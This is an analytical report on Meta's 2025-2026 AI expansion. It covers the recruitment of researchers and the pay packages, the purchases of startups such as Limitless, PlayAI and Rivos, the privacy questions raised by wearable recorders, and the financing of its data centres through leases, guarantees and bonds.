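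Many people still refused. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of them had turned it down. *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a podcast in which Chen said that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and delivered it by hand to researchers he wanted to hire. Chen began sending restaurant soup to his own candidates.

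Of the eleven recruits whom Zuckerberg named in his memo of 30 June, seven had worked at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at the voice startup Sesame. Eight had worked on reasoning models, according to the memo's descriptions, which Fortune printed. Meta did not yet have a reasoning model. Trapit Bansal had helped to create OpenAI's first reasoning models, and Jack Rae had led work on reasoning for Google's Gemini 2.5. Ji Lin had worked on Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser.

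Of the other three, Huiwen Chang had worked on image generation and Johan Schalkwyk on speech. Joel Pobar had worked on inference (running trained models) at Anthropic and had previously spent 11 years at Meta.

Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that four of the OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, signed with Meta on the same Friday. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and in July Zuckerberg made him chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Three more researchers, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office the year before, also moved to Meta together. People who already know how to work together can start faster, so hiring them in groups gave Meta some of the benefit of buying a small company.

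### The companies that refused to sell

Meta held talks in 2025 about buying Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Reuters' *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025), which cites The Verge. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. The talks with Thinking Machines and Perplexity failed because Meta and the startups disagreed about price and strategy.

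Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion, more than twice what Meta paid for its share of Scale. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell the company or to join Meta. Meta then began talks with the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and his investment partner Nat Friedman, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Poaches the CEO of a $32 Billion AI Startup*. Both agreed to join.

To recruit them, Meta arranged to buy part of NFDG, the venture capital fund they ran together. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* puts the share at 49%, the same as Meta's share in Scale. Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025) lists Perplexity among the fund's investments and says it was unclear what would happen to those investments. NFDG had also backed Safe Superintelligence. If Meta's share of the fund included both investments, Meta became a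 small indirect owner of two companies that had refused to sell to it.

Gross was only a partial substitute for Safe Superintelligence. He was an experienced founder and investor who knew many people in AI, but the company's leading scientist was Sutskever, who stayed and took over as chief executive.

Meta had more success hiring from Thinking Machines. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup, had worked at Meta for 11 years before moving to OpenAI in 2023. He rejected Meta's first offer but joined in October 2025. A second co-founder, Luke Metz, joined Meta in August 2026 after another period at OpenAI, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

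Hiring the founders costs less than buying the company, because the buyer doesn't have to pay the other shareholders. It also usually avoids a merger review. But the startup keeps its code, its data and the rest of its staff. Hiring is therefore a reasonable substitute when a company consists mainly of a few researchers and their plans, as the two new labs did. Meta could not have obtained Perplexity's search product, which people already used, by hiring a few of its engineers. Manus, which had a working agent and paying customers, was a closer replacement for Perplexity.

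### What the pay figures meant

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay, and that none of his best people had accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). Four OpenAI researchers signed with Meta ten days later.

*Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Andrew Bosworth, the officer in question, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest". Bosworth acknowledged that Meta was paying a premium for "a small number of leadership roles". But he said the $100 million was not a signing bonus and consisted of "all these different things", in remarks that Siegler quotes. Lucas Beyer, one of the three researchers from Zurich, called the claim that he was getting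 $100 million "fake news", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025).

Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted Meta's recruits to look like mercenaries, and Bosworth was speaking to thousands of employees who had received no such offer. Wired's reporting largely reconciles the two accounts. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* summarises it as showing that Meta offered some people $100 million as total pay for the first year of a longer contract. Altman was therefore probably right about the size of the largest offers, but wrong to call them signing bonuses.

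The best-known individual packages were:

| Researcher | Reported value | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on foundation models | $200 million | Spread over several years | Joined Meta |
| Matt Deitke, co-founder of the startup Vercept | $250 million | Four years, with up to $100 million in the first | Joined Meta |
| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion | Required top bonuses and strong growth in Meta's shares | Refused, then joined months later for an undisclosed amount |

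Deitke was 24 and had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. He had worked on Molmo, a model that handles images and text, and his startup was developing agents. He turned down about $125 million, and Meta doubled its offer to about $250 million after he met Zuckerberg. The New York Times first reported the $250 million figure, and Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeats it with the terms in the table. Storyboard18 adds that the offer combined stock and cash. Zuckerberg said in mid-July that many of the published pay figures were inaccurate, but he said this two weeks before the report on Deitke appeared.

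A package like this usually consists of a salary, a signing bonus and a large stock award. The company hands over the shares in instalments, a process called vesting, as long as the employee still works there. It normally fixes the number of shares at the start, so the award's value rises and falls with the share price. Part of the pay may also depend on the employee's performance.

Take an invented package of $100 million over four years, made up of a $10 million signing bonus, a salary of $500,000 a year and $88 million of stock that vests in equal parts every three months. Someone who left after a year would have received:

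$10 million + $0.5 million + $22 million = $32.5 million

If the share price had fallen by 20% just after the award, the total for that year would be $28.1 million. At that lower price, someone who stayed all four years would receive $82.4 million. All these amounts are before tax.

Some of the money can also replace shares that recruits lose by leaving their old employers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta compensated people for such losses. A researcher who gave up $40 million of OpenAI shares for a $100 million package would be only $60 million better off.

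Meta seems to have paid its top recruits faster than in the invented example. Lutz (2025) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* that the stock often vested immediately and that the largest packages were worth $300 million over four years. Fast payment helps to persuade people who already own valuable shares elsewhere, but it gives them less reason to stay. The retention pool for Manus's employees paid only those who stayed. Deitke's reported terms were a compromise between the two, as he could earn up to 40% of the money in his first year but would lose at least $150 million if he then left.

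### Why a researcher might be worth $250 million

A very small improvement in a very large computing budget can pay for an expensive researcher. Meta does not publish what it spends on training models, so suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year on computing for its experiments and training runs. It hires a researcher for $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. The hire pays for itself if the researcher finds ways to get the same results with 1.25% less computing:

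$62.5 million ÷ $5 billion = 1.25%

If only one in four hires finds anything useful, that person has to save 5% to pay for all four. If the lab could instead have hired a researcher on $2.5 million a year who would have found a 1% saving, the expensive one has to save 2.2% to be the better choice. An idea may also be worth paying for only until other labs publish it, possibly within months.

These are still modest targets for a lab with a $5 billion budget. A lab that spent $200 million a year on computing would need to save 31% of it to justify the same salary, so only the richest companies can sensibly make such offers.

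The benefit can also be a better product rather than a cheaper one. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the Washington Post, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that a person who could raise Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. An increase of 0.16% for one year would cover the $100 million. But Goldfarb said of the recruits that it was "not obvious that they’re being over- or underpaid", because nobody knew how much AI would change business.

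The calculation depends on knowing which researchers will make the difference. Past successes are a poor guide because large teams build these models. In his memo, Zuckerberg credits five of the eleven recruits with work on a single model, GPT-4o. All five may have been essential, or the decisive ideas may have come from someone who stayed at OpenAI.

Pay also depends on bargaining. According to Roytburg, industry insiders estimate that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide can advance the leading models on their own. When several rich companies want the same few people, each has to offer roughly what the next bidder would pay. Some candidates reportedly compared offers and planned their negotiations in group chats.

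Chen, who worked for a competitor and may have exaggerated, said Meta had set aside $10 billion for recruiting. Even that would be only about a seventh of the $72 billion Meta thought it might spend on capital projects in 2025.

### Morale, loyalty and teamwork

The most immediate objection to such pay is its effect on Meta's existing staff. According to Lutz, the median Meta research scientist earns about $400,000 a year before stock and bonuses, which can double or triple that amount. If they doubled it to $800,000, Deitke would earn on average 78 times as much as a typical colleague. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the investment firm Lightspeed, warned that existing staff could feel undervalued and that Meta might "have attrition problems". Any estimate of what a star researcher is worth has to include the cost of replacing people who leave for this reason.

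Another objection is that people who move for money can do so again. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, doubted in June that money alone would solve Meta's difficulties. Chen argued that researchers stayed at OpenAI because they believed in its direction and its chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) first. He had not heard anyone, even those with offers from Meta, predict that Meta would get there first. But OpenAI did not rely on their belief alone, and also made counteroffers.

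Anton also thought a company needs cohesion as well as talent, and said it was "not great to just have a trophy case of researchers". Leading scientists may each expect to choose the direction of the work, while a large training run requires everyone to accept one plan. But Anton noted that a famous recruit attracts others. Meta's early hires from OpenAI probably made the later ones easier to recruit.

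### Who left

The first departures came within weeks. In late August 2025, The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI. According to a later report by The Verge, *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), only Knight had left Wang's TBD Lab. Verma and another recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, had reportedly never started there.

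Business Insider, as summarised by TipRanks, counted at least eight departures from the division in its first two months. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure. Meta replied that some turnover was normal for an organisation of that size. Eight is a small share of roughly 3,000 people, but new recruits need colleagues who know how Meta's systems work. Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI efforts at Meta, also left to join OpenAI.

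On 22 October Meta cut about 600 of the division's jobs, a fifth of them. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab, where Wang had put many of the expensive recruits. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. This fits his advice to Zuckerberg in April to rely on a few very talented people. If each of the 600 jobs cost Meta $800,000 a year, together they cost $480 million a year, about as much as eight packages like Deitke's. Meta could easily have afforded both, so saving money was probably not the main reason for the cuts. But staff who already felt undervalued had now seen the company protect its newest and best-paid employees.

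Yann LeCun left Meta in November to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, more because of the direction of research than because of pay. He was FAIR's first head and had argued for years that language models alone would not produce human-level intelligence, but Meta was now organising its research around those models.

Tulloch's exit was a clearer setback for the recruiting campaign. He was one of Meta's best-paid researchers, and he told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving, about eleven months after he joined. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September, so the company had his help with the launch. His reasons for leaving are unclear, as is how much of his pay he had received.

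Other labs were losing prominent people at the same time. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with three senior colleagues to start a company. Barret Zoph, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, moved from OpenAI to Google that month. Metz had joined Meta only weeks before Tulloch's announcement.

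Meta continued to lose long-serving staff too. Rohit Patel, a director in the division, left after eight years at the company to found a small AI business, according to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*. Meta has not published how many of its 2025 recruits remain. The press also covers famous people's departures far more than their decisions to stay, so these cases can't show whether Meta keeps its researchers longer than its rivals do.

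## Limitless and the other small startups

Besides hiring individual researchers, Meta bought several lesser-known startups outright in 2025. The last before Manus was Limitless, a Denver company whose clip-on device recorded its owner's conversations. Earlier that year, Meta had bought the voice startups PlayAI and WaveForms and the chip designer Rivos.

### From Rewind to the Pendant

The company behind Limitless began with Rewind, a computer program released in November 2022. Asplund's *Why Meta bought Limitless* describes it as an always-on recorder of a computer's screen and sound. The program made the text in its screen recordings searchable, so users could look for a phrase they had seen in an email or heard in a video call weeks earlier. They could also ask a chatbot about the recordings.

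In April 2024 the company renamed itself Limitless and turned to recording conversations away from the computer. Its $99 Pendant was 1.25 inches wide, hung from the neck or clipped to a shirt, and ran for about 100 hours on a charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires Sam Altman-backed AI wearable startup Limitless* (2025). A voice reached each of its several tiny microphones at a slightly different moment, and the device used those differences to favour sound from one direction and reduce background noise, a technique called beamforming. The software then transcribed the conversation, picked out the main points and made everything searchable, so the owner could later check, for example, what a colleague had promised at a meeting.

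Engadget's *Meta's latest acquisition suggests hardware plans beyond glasses and headsets* fairly calls the Pendant "essentially a clip-on Bluetooth microphone". Most of its value was in the software, and Limitless sold subscriptions to people who wanted to process more audio each month.

Limitless had raised about $33 million from First Round Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Sam Altman. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had complained that summer about Meta's offers to his staff. He was presumably among the people Meta paid for the company.

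### The terms of the sale

The companies announced the deal on 5 December 2025 and did not disclose the price. Limitless told customers that it would stop selling the Pendant but support existing ones "for at least another year". It made its most expensive plan free and closed Rewind. Meta moved the startup's engineers and technology into Reality Labs, its hardware division, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Acquires AI-Wearables Start-Up Limitless as it Doubles Down on ‘Personal Superintelligence’*. Asplund calls the purchase an acqui-hire, and the terms support that description, since Meta kept the team and stopped selling the team's products.

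Limitless ended its service in the European Union, Britain, Brazil, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and China. Privacy law may explain some of these withdrawals. TechInformed reports that customers there had two weeks, until 19 December, to export their data. Customers elsewhere could keep using their devices if they accepted a new privacy policy, with support guaranteed until early December 2026.

### The Muse Charm

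In May 2026 the press reported on a leaked memo by Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business. The memo included a plan for an AI pendant that Meta's staff would begin testing by spring 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta's leaked memo reveals AI pendant, supersensing glasses, and enterprise wearables strategy*. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI pendant* says the pendant builds on the Limitless purchase.

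Meta had another small device in shops sooner, the Muse Charm, a $299 gadget for using its AI agent, Muse. Zuckerberg unveiled it on 23 September, and it went on sale in the first week of December. It has a 2-inch touchscreen, two cameras, microphones and its own 5G connection. Meta markets it partly as a notetaker, and it can take notes in meetings, as the Pendant did. The agent can also manage a calendar and, with the user's approval, buy things.

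Limitless seems to have contributed little to the Charm. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026) traces the device to Meta's superintelligence group and a new design lab under Alan Dye, formerly Apple's head of interface design. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) adds that it began as a 3D-printed experiment in Dye's studio, whose first recruits started work in February. Limitless's engineers may have helped with the note-taking, but the similarity between the two products is not evidence of this. The pendant in Himel's memo is probably a separate device, since Meta was selling the Charm months before it planned to start testing the pendant.

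Either device would enter a market with a poor record. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push*, points out that two earlier AI wearables, the Humane AI Pin and the Friend pin, have been discontinued. But Meta can build on its smart glasses, which sold more than seven million units in 2025. Asplund expects glasses and earbuds to absorb the functions of AI pendants. If he is right, Meta may get more use from Limitless's software in its glasses than in a new pendant.

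### Why an agent would need a record of the day

In his 2025 statement for Meta, Zuckerberg argued that glasses could understand their wearer's situation by picking up what the wearer sees and hears. An agent like Manus's can search the web and read the files it receives, but people say many useful things that they never write down.

Suppose a user's friend Maria recommends a dentist over lunch and suggests going to the cinema on the 14th. That evening, the user tells an agent to book an appointment with Maria's dentist, but not on the day of the film. If the agent has a record of the lunch, it can find the dentist's name and the date and make the booking. Otherwise, it has to ask the user, who may have forgotten both.

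A full record of someone's conversations soon becomes too long for a model to read at once. Two hours of conversation a day, at 150 words a minute, comes to 18,000 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens. The record would reach 200,000 tokens in just over eight days, and Manus's chief scientist had found that models often began to give worse answers at around that length. After a year, it would be nearly nine million tokens. The agent therefore has to search the record and read only the relevant passages. Limitless had been working on that kind of search for three years, which gave Meta a reason to want its team as well as its microphone.

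Himel's memo goes further and describes "supersensing" glasses that would keep their cameras and sensors running for hours. The assistant could then notice that the wearer had left home without their keys, or remind them to buy an ingredient for dinner. The glasses would have to record before anyone knew what would matter. But Meta says that the Charm's microphone and camera are not always on and that the device will not record proactively, so it could help with Maria's dentist only if the user had started it at lunch.

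The benefit is easy to exaggerate, because an agent with access to someone's email and calendar can already find many of their plans there. Records can also be wrong. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026) warns that automatic summaries may leave out nuance or misrepresent the context, and that people then rely on them to make decisions. An agent makes an error worse by acting on it. If the transcript has the 4th instead of the 14th, the agent may book the dentist for the evening of the film.

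### The people who have not agreed

Maria never bought a recorder or accepted its terms. A wearer may have agreed to let Meta review the material they share with its AI or use it to improve products, but the people around them may not have (Fortune, 2026).

More than a dozen American states require everyone in a private conversation to consent before anyone records it, Mark McCreary of the law firm Fox Rothschild told UC Today. He added that courts have generally treated a visible cue, such as the light on Meta's camera glasses, as a way of giving notice. The camera-free glasses that Meta began shipping in October 2026 can still record sound but give bystanders no clear signal, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026). Jitesh Ubrani, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said in the same article that Meta needed a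 way to warn people even when recording only audio.

One reply to the objection is that Maria's friend could have remembered the lunch, or written notes afterwards, without asking her. Some users also have a lot to gain. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) gives the example of a person with a visual impairment who asks their glasses where in the room they left their keys, and argues that these features use the camera in a fundamentally different way from ordinary photography.

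That argument is persuasive if the device captures an image of the room, answers and deletes the image. It is much less persuasive for a searchable archive, which is useful only because it keeps what it records. A recording also preserves Maria's exact words, including remarks her friend would have forgotten, and other people can copy it or demand it in a lawsuit.

Control of the archive can also change. Someone who let a friend record them with a Pendant in early 2025 had agreed, at most, to a small startup storing their words. By the end of the year Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, owned that startup. The friend, as a Limitless customer, could accept the new terms or delete the data, but Limitless did not offer that choice to the people who had been recorded. Mayer Brown makes a similar point about meetings, where it increasingly matters what happens to a recording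 over time and whether it is put to new uses. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) notes that Meta has not said how long it keeps meeting audio from the Charm.

The owner has to start the Charm deliberately, which is better than constant recording because it gives them a moment to ask permission. The objection to recording people without their consent is stronger for the supersensing glasses, since nobody can ask everyone they meet in a day.

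### PlayAI and WaveForms

An assistant that people wear has to speak and listen well, and Meta bought two startups for this in the summer of 2025.

Meta completed the purchase of PlayAI in July, according to Bloomberg's *Meta acquires voice AI startup PlayAI, continuing to add talent* (2025). *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta confirmed the deal but not the price, and that all 35 employees were to join. PlayAI had started with a browser extension that read articles aloud. By the time of the sale, its main product was a voice model that handled more than 30 languages, which businesses could use to create voice agents for sales and customer support. ETCentric's *Meta Platforms Acquires Real-Time Voice Tech Startup PlayAI* quotes an internal memo that lists Meta AI, wearables, AI characters and audio content as uses for the team's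 work, all of them Meta's own products. The whole team was also to report to Johan Schalkwyk, one of Zuckerberg's first eleven recruits, so PlayAI's service for other businesses was unlikely to last long.

WaveForms was younger and had less to sell. Huang broke the news of the purchase in August in *Meta Acquires AI Audio Startup WaveForms* and described the startup as working on AI that could understand emotion. A plain transcript loses the speaker's tone, which shows whether "fine" expresses pleasure or irritation.

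Alexis Conneau, one of WaveForms' two founders, had spent nearly eight years on audio research at Meta before leading audio work on GPT-4o at OpenAI. The Decoder reported that he and his co-founder, Coralie Lemaitre, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. WaveForms had raised $40 million at a $200 million valuation the previous December. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly acquires voice AI startup WaveForms* (2025) infers from this that the price was in the hundreds of millions. That is only a guess, but even $200 million would have been a lot for a company founded in 2024. Meta was mainly paying to rehire Conneau and acquire his research.

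Meta Superintelligence Labs later helped develop the Charm, which users control mostly by talking. The two voice teams may well have contributed to it.

### Rivos

Rivos, based in Santa Clara, California, designed chips using RISC-V, an open alternative to the chip architectures of Arm, Intel and AMD. Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025) reported that it was also developing a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Dastin and Hu reported Meta's deal to buy Rivos on 30 September 2025, and a source told them that Meta was one of Rivos's biggest customers. Three days later Meta's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), confirmed that Meta had signed a definitive agreement.

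Meta already designed its own AI chips, called MTIA, but still spent billions of dollars a year on GPUs from Nvidia and others. Rivos could help it replace some of those GPUs. Its processor was closer than MTIA to Nvidia's design, which lets programmers write code as if each small piece of data had its own program. That makes the chip easier to adapt to new kinds of work.

The price of Rivos was not public at first. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, put it at more than $2.5 billion, about as much as Meta reportedly paid for Manus. They write that Meta wanted only the team working on GPUs and other AI chips, but Rivos's founders insisted on selling the whole company. The purchase also gave Meta people who could manage the manufacture and testing of its chips without a partner such as Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have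 built such a team itself for perhaps $100 million a year, so the purchase price would have funded the team for about 25 years.

The integration went badly, by their account. Meta cancelled Olympus, the chip that was to use Rivos's GPU design, because the hardware was too ambitious and the software was far from ready. Existing managers divided the Rivos engineers among their own projects. Meta laid off about 30% of those who had joined, and others left for a new chip startup after their first Meta shares vested in May 2026.

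Ma and colleagues relied partly on Meta chip employees, some of whom resented the newcomers' higher pay and titles, so the reporting may make the mood seem too bleak. That resentment gives less reason to doubt the cancelled chip and the layoffs. Meta still plans to use Rivos's technology in a chip called Phoebe, but does not expect to send the finished design to a factory until 2028, and some of its staff think it could eventually cancel that chip too.

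## Data centres and the contracts that pay for them

Meta needs buildings with enough electricity and cooling for its chips, both those it designs and those it buys from Nvidia. It spends far more on these data centres than on startups and researchers. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent about as much on capital projects each week as the reported price of Manus.

### Capital expenditure since 2024

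Meta's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lasting assets, was about $39 billion in 2024. In 2025 Meta spent $72.2 billion, 84% more, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect between $115 billion and $135 billion that year. In April Meta (2026) raised the range to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It has since raised only the lower end, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

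Meta spent $19.8 billion in the first quarter, $31.1 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third, a total of $85.8 billion. It would have to spend another $49 billion in the fourth quarter, about 40% more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its range.

Meta spends the money mainly on servers, data centres and network equipment. At the end of March 2026, it owned servers and network equipment that had cost $106 billion and buildings that had cost $59 billion. It had spent another $61 billion on unfinished projects.

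These purchases reduce profit slowly because a company spreads the cost of an asset over the years it expects to use it, which is called depreciation. Meta's depreciation on servers and network equipment was $4.38 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $2.63 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it writes off the equipment in a little under six years. If Meta buys $60 billion of servers in one year, its profit will be about $10 billion a year lower until they are written off, but it pays the cash almost immediately.

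Meta's capital expenditure excludes the rent it pays cloud companies for servers, which it counts as a running cost. It also excludes what other investors spend on buildings that Meta will rent from them. Meta's largest known arrangement of this type is in Louisiana.

### The Louisiana venture

In October 2025 Meta set up a venture to develop its Hyperion data centre campus in Louisiana. Meta owns 20%, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The owners agreed to pay the development cost of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes, so Meta's share is about $5.4 billion.

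Meta will rent the campus from the venture. The leases begin in 2029 and commit Meta to paying $12.31 billion over the initial four-year term, or about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can renew each lease for a total of up to 20 years. This flexibility is useful because Meta does not know how much computing it will need when the initial term ends in 2033.

The short leases are a problem for the other investors because four years of rent would cover less than half of the development cost. If Meta then left, they would need a new tenant for an enormous campus in rural Louisiana. Meta therefore gave them a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if a building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. These sums total about $28 billion at first and fall over time.

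Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the agreed sum has fallen to $25 billion, and the campus is worth $15 billion. Meta would owe the $10 billion difference. Including rent, it would have paid $22.3 billion for four years' use, or $5.6 billion a year instead of $3.1 billion for rent alone. If the campus were worth $26 billion, Meta would owe nothing beyond the rent.

Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion as of 31 March 2026. It has four parts:

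| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of Meta's existing investment in the venture | $2.37 billion |
| Money Meta still has to contribute | about $3.3 billion |
| Initial lease commitments | $12.31 billion |
| Maximum payment under the guarantee | about $28 billion |
| Total | $45.99 billion |

Meta does not give the second amount. Subtracting the other amounts from the total leaves a figure close to the $3.0 billion that remains of Meta's $5.4 billion share, and rounding could explain the difference.

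Meta is very unlikely to lose $45.99 billion, because the campus would have to become worthless. The rent also pays for a campus Meta wants to use. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable and has recorded no liability for it. But the guarantee would be most expensive in the conditions that would make Meta want to leave. If Meta needed less computing because demand for AI was lower than companies had expected, other companies would not pay much for the campus either.

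### Why the campus is not on Meta's balance sheet

Meta's balance sheet includes its $2.37 billion stake in the venture, but not the campus or the venture's debts. Under American accounting rules, a company with even a small stake in a business must include that business in its accounts if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the business's results and a significant share of the gains or losses.

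Meta manages the construction and property, and will be the tenant. But it concluded that the most important activity was "remarketing" the campus, which means negotiating with later tenants and selling buildings. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does not include the venture in its accounts. It acknowledges that the conclusion required significant judgment.

The reasoning is sound if Meta leaves after four years, since the investors' returns would then depend on who rented or bought the campus next. It is less convincing if Meta stays for 20 years, because there would be little remarketing to do and the venture's income would depend on Meta's decisions to renew. Including the campus would not have changed Meta's accounts much, however, since even the full $27 billion is about 7% of the $395 billion of assets Meta had in March 2026.

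In July 2026 Zuckerberg announced a similar arrangement in Texas, a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso. Four months earlier, Meta had approved a plan to transfer $1.48 billion of land and unfinished data centre assets to an outside partner for joint development. The El Paso site may have been part of that plan.

### Leases, cloud contracts and bonds

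Meta has also signed leases for many data centres that are not ready to use. BTW Media explains that such a lease usually becomes a liability on the balance sheet only when it begins, which can be years after signing. In March 2026 Meta's balance sheet showed $28 billion of liabilities for operating leases, the most common type. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), in the notes to its accounts, lists another $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun. Some start as late as 2036, and they last up to 30 years. They presumably include the $12.31 billion for Louisiana.

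The same notes disclose $237.67 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel. Most of this is for cloud computing, servers, networks and data centres, but it also covers headsets and other consumer devices from Reality Labs, and Meta does not publish the split. Both totals have grown extraordinarily fast:

| 2026 | 31 March | 30 June | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $182.9 billion | $279.0 billion | $355.7 billion |
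| Contracts Meta cannot cancel | $237.7 billion | $349.3 billion | $454.5 billion |
| Together | $420.6 billion | $628.3 billion | $810.2 billion |

Bloomberg's widely repeated figure of $825 billion, cited in InternetUA's *Компанія Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), includes up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy over five years. Meta will owe less if the provider can sell that capacity to other customers. The $825 billion total could also be too low, because Meta counts only the minimum payment when a contract has a variable price, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026).

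The $825 billion is payment for buildings, electricity and computing that Meta will receive, not debt from money it has borrowed. The lease total also includes rent due in distant years, with no discount for the delay. A lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total. At 5% interest, however, Meta could cover all the payments by setting aside about $12.5 billion when the lease begins, and the liability on its balance sheet would be about that size.

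The payments due soon are a better guide to the pressure on Meta's finances. In March Meta was contracted to pay $47.7 billion in 2027. By June that had risen to $81.7 billion, and by September to $121.4 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Meta's operations generated $115.8 billion of cash in 2025. The comparison is rough, because that cash is what remains after cloud rent and other running costs, but it shows that Meta has already committed much of its 2027 income.

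Meta does not name its suppliers in these notes, but three of its cloud deals became public in 2025. In August, within weeks of Meta hiring researchers from Google, the press reported a six-year cloud contract between the two companies worth more than $10 billion. In September the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion through 2031, and in November a smaller competitor, Nebius, announced a five-year contract worth about $3 billion. Together the three deals are worth roughly $27 billion, about a ninth of the value of the contracts Meta had in March 2026.

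Meta borrowed to help pay for this spending. It sold $30 billion of bonds at the end of October 2025 and raised another $24.9 billion from long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026. Its long-term debt rose from about $29 billion before the October sale to $83.7 billion at the end of June 2026, then fell to about $80.9 billion by September, probably because Meta moved bonds due within a year to a different line of its accounts. Meta also stopped buying back its own shares, after spending $26.3 billion on them in the first nine months of 2025.

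Meta still had $90.3 billion of cash and securities in June, more than its long-term debt. Another $13.8 billion was in restricted accounts, up from $3.2 billion at the end of 2025. At least $5 billion of that was to go into escrow, where an outside party holds it until Meta has met its obligations under a purchase contract. In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it plans to use for acquisitions and infrastructure. These would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

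### Legal charges and AI costs

Meta's profit fell in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of its spending on AI and partly because of legal expenses and severance pay. Operating income fell 8% to $18.8 billion, although revenue rose 28% (Meta, 2026). Fortune (2026) attributed the lower profit to the legal expenses and severance pay, while *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, 2026) emphasised the cost of AI.

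Operating income fell that quarter because of $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance for about 8,000 employees. Without these charges it would have risen by 9%, still much more slowly than revenue. Revenue was $13.3 billion higher than a year earlier, but Meta's other costs rose by $11.4 billion. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, attributed the higher costs partly to depreciation, rented cloud capacity and new technical employees, particularly in AI. She also mentioned what Meta paid for tokens from other companies' AI models.

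Legal charges were much larger in the third quarter, when Meta recorded a charge of about $10 billion after settling with the attorneys general of most American states over its apps' effects on teenagers. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, but would have been $22.9 billion without the charge. That would have been an increase of about 12%. Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after costs, would also have been higher without the charge, at 35%, compared with 40% a year earlier. This five-point fall roughly measures the effect of Meta's higher ordinary costs, including AI, on its profitability.

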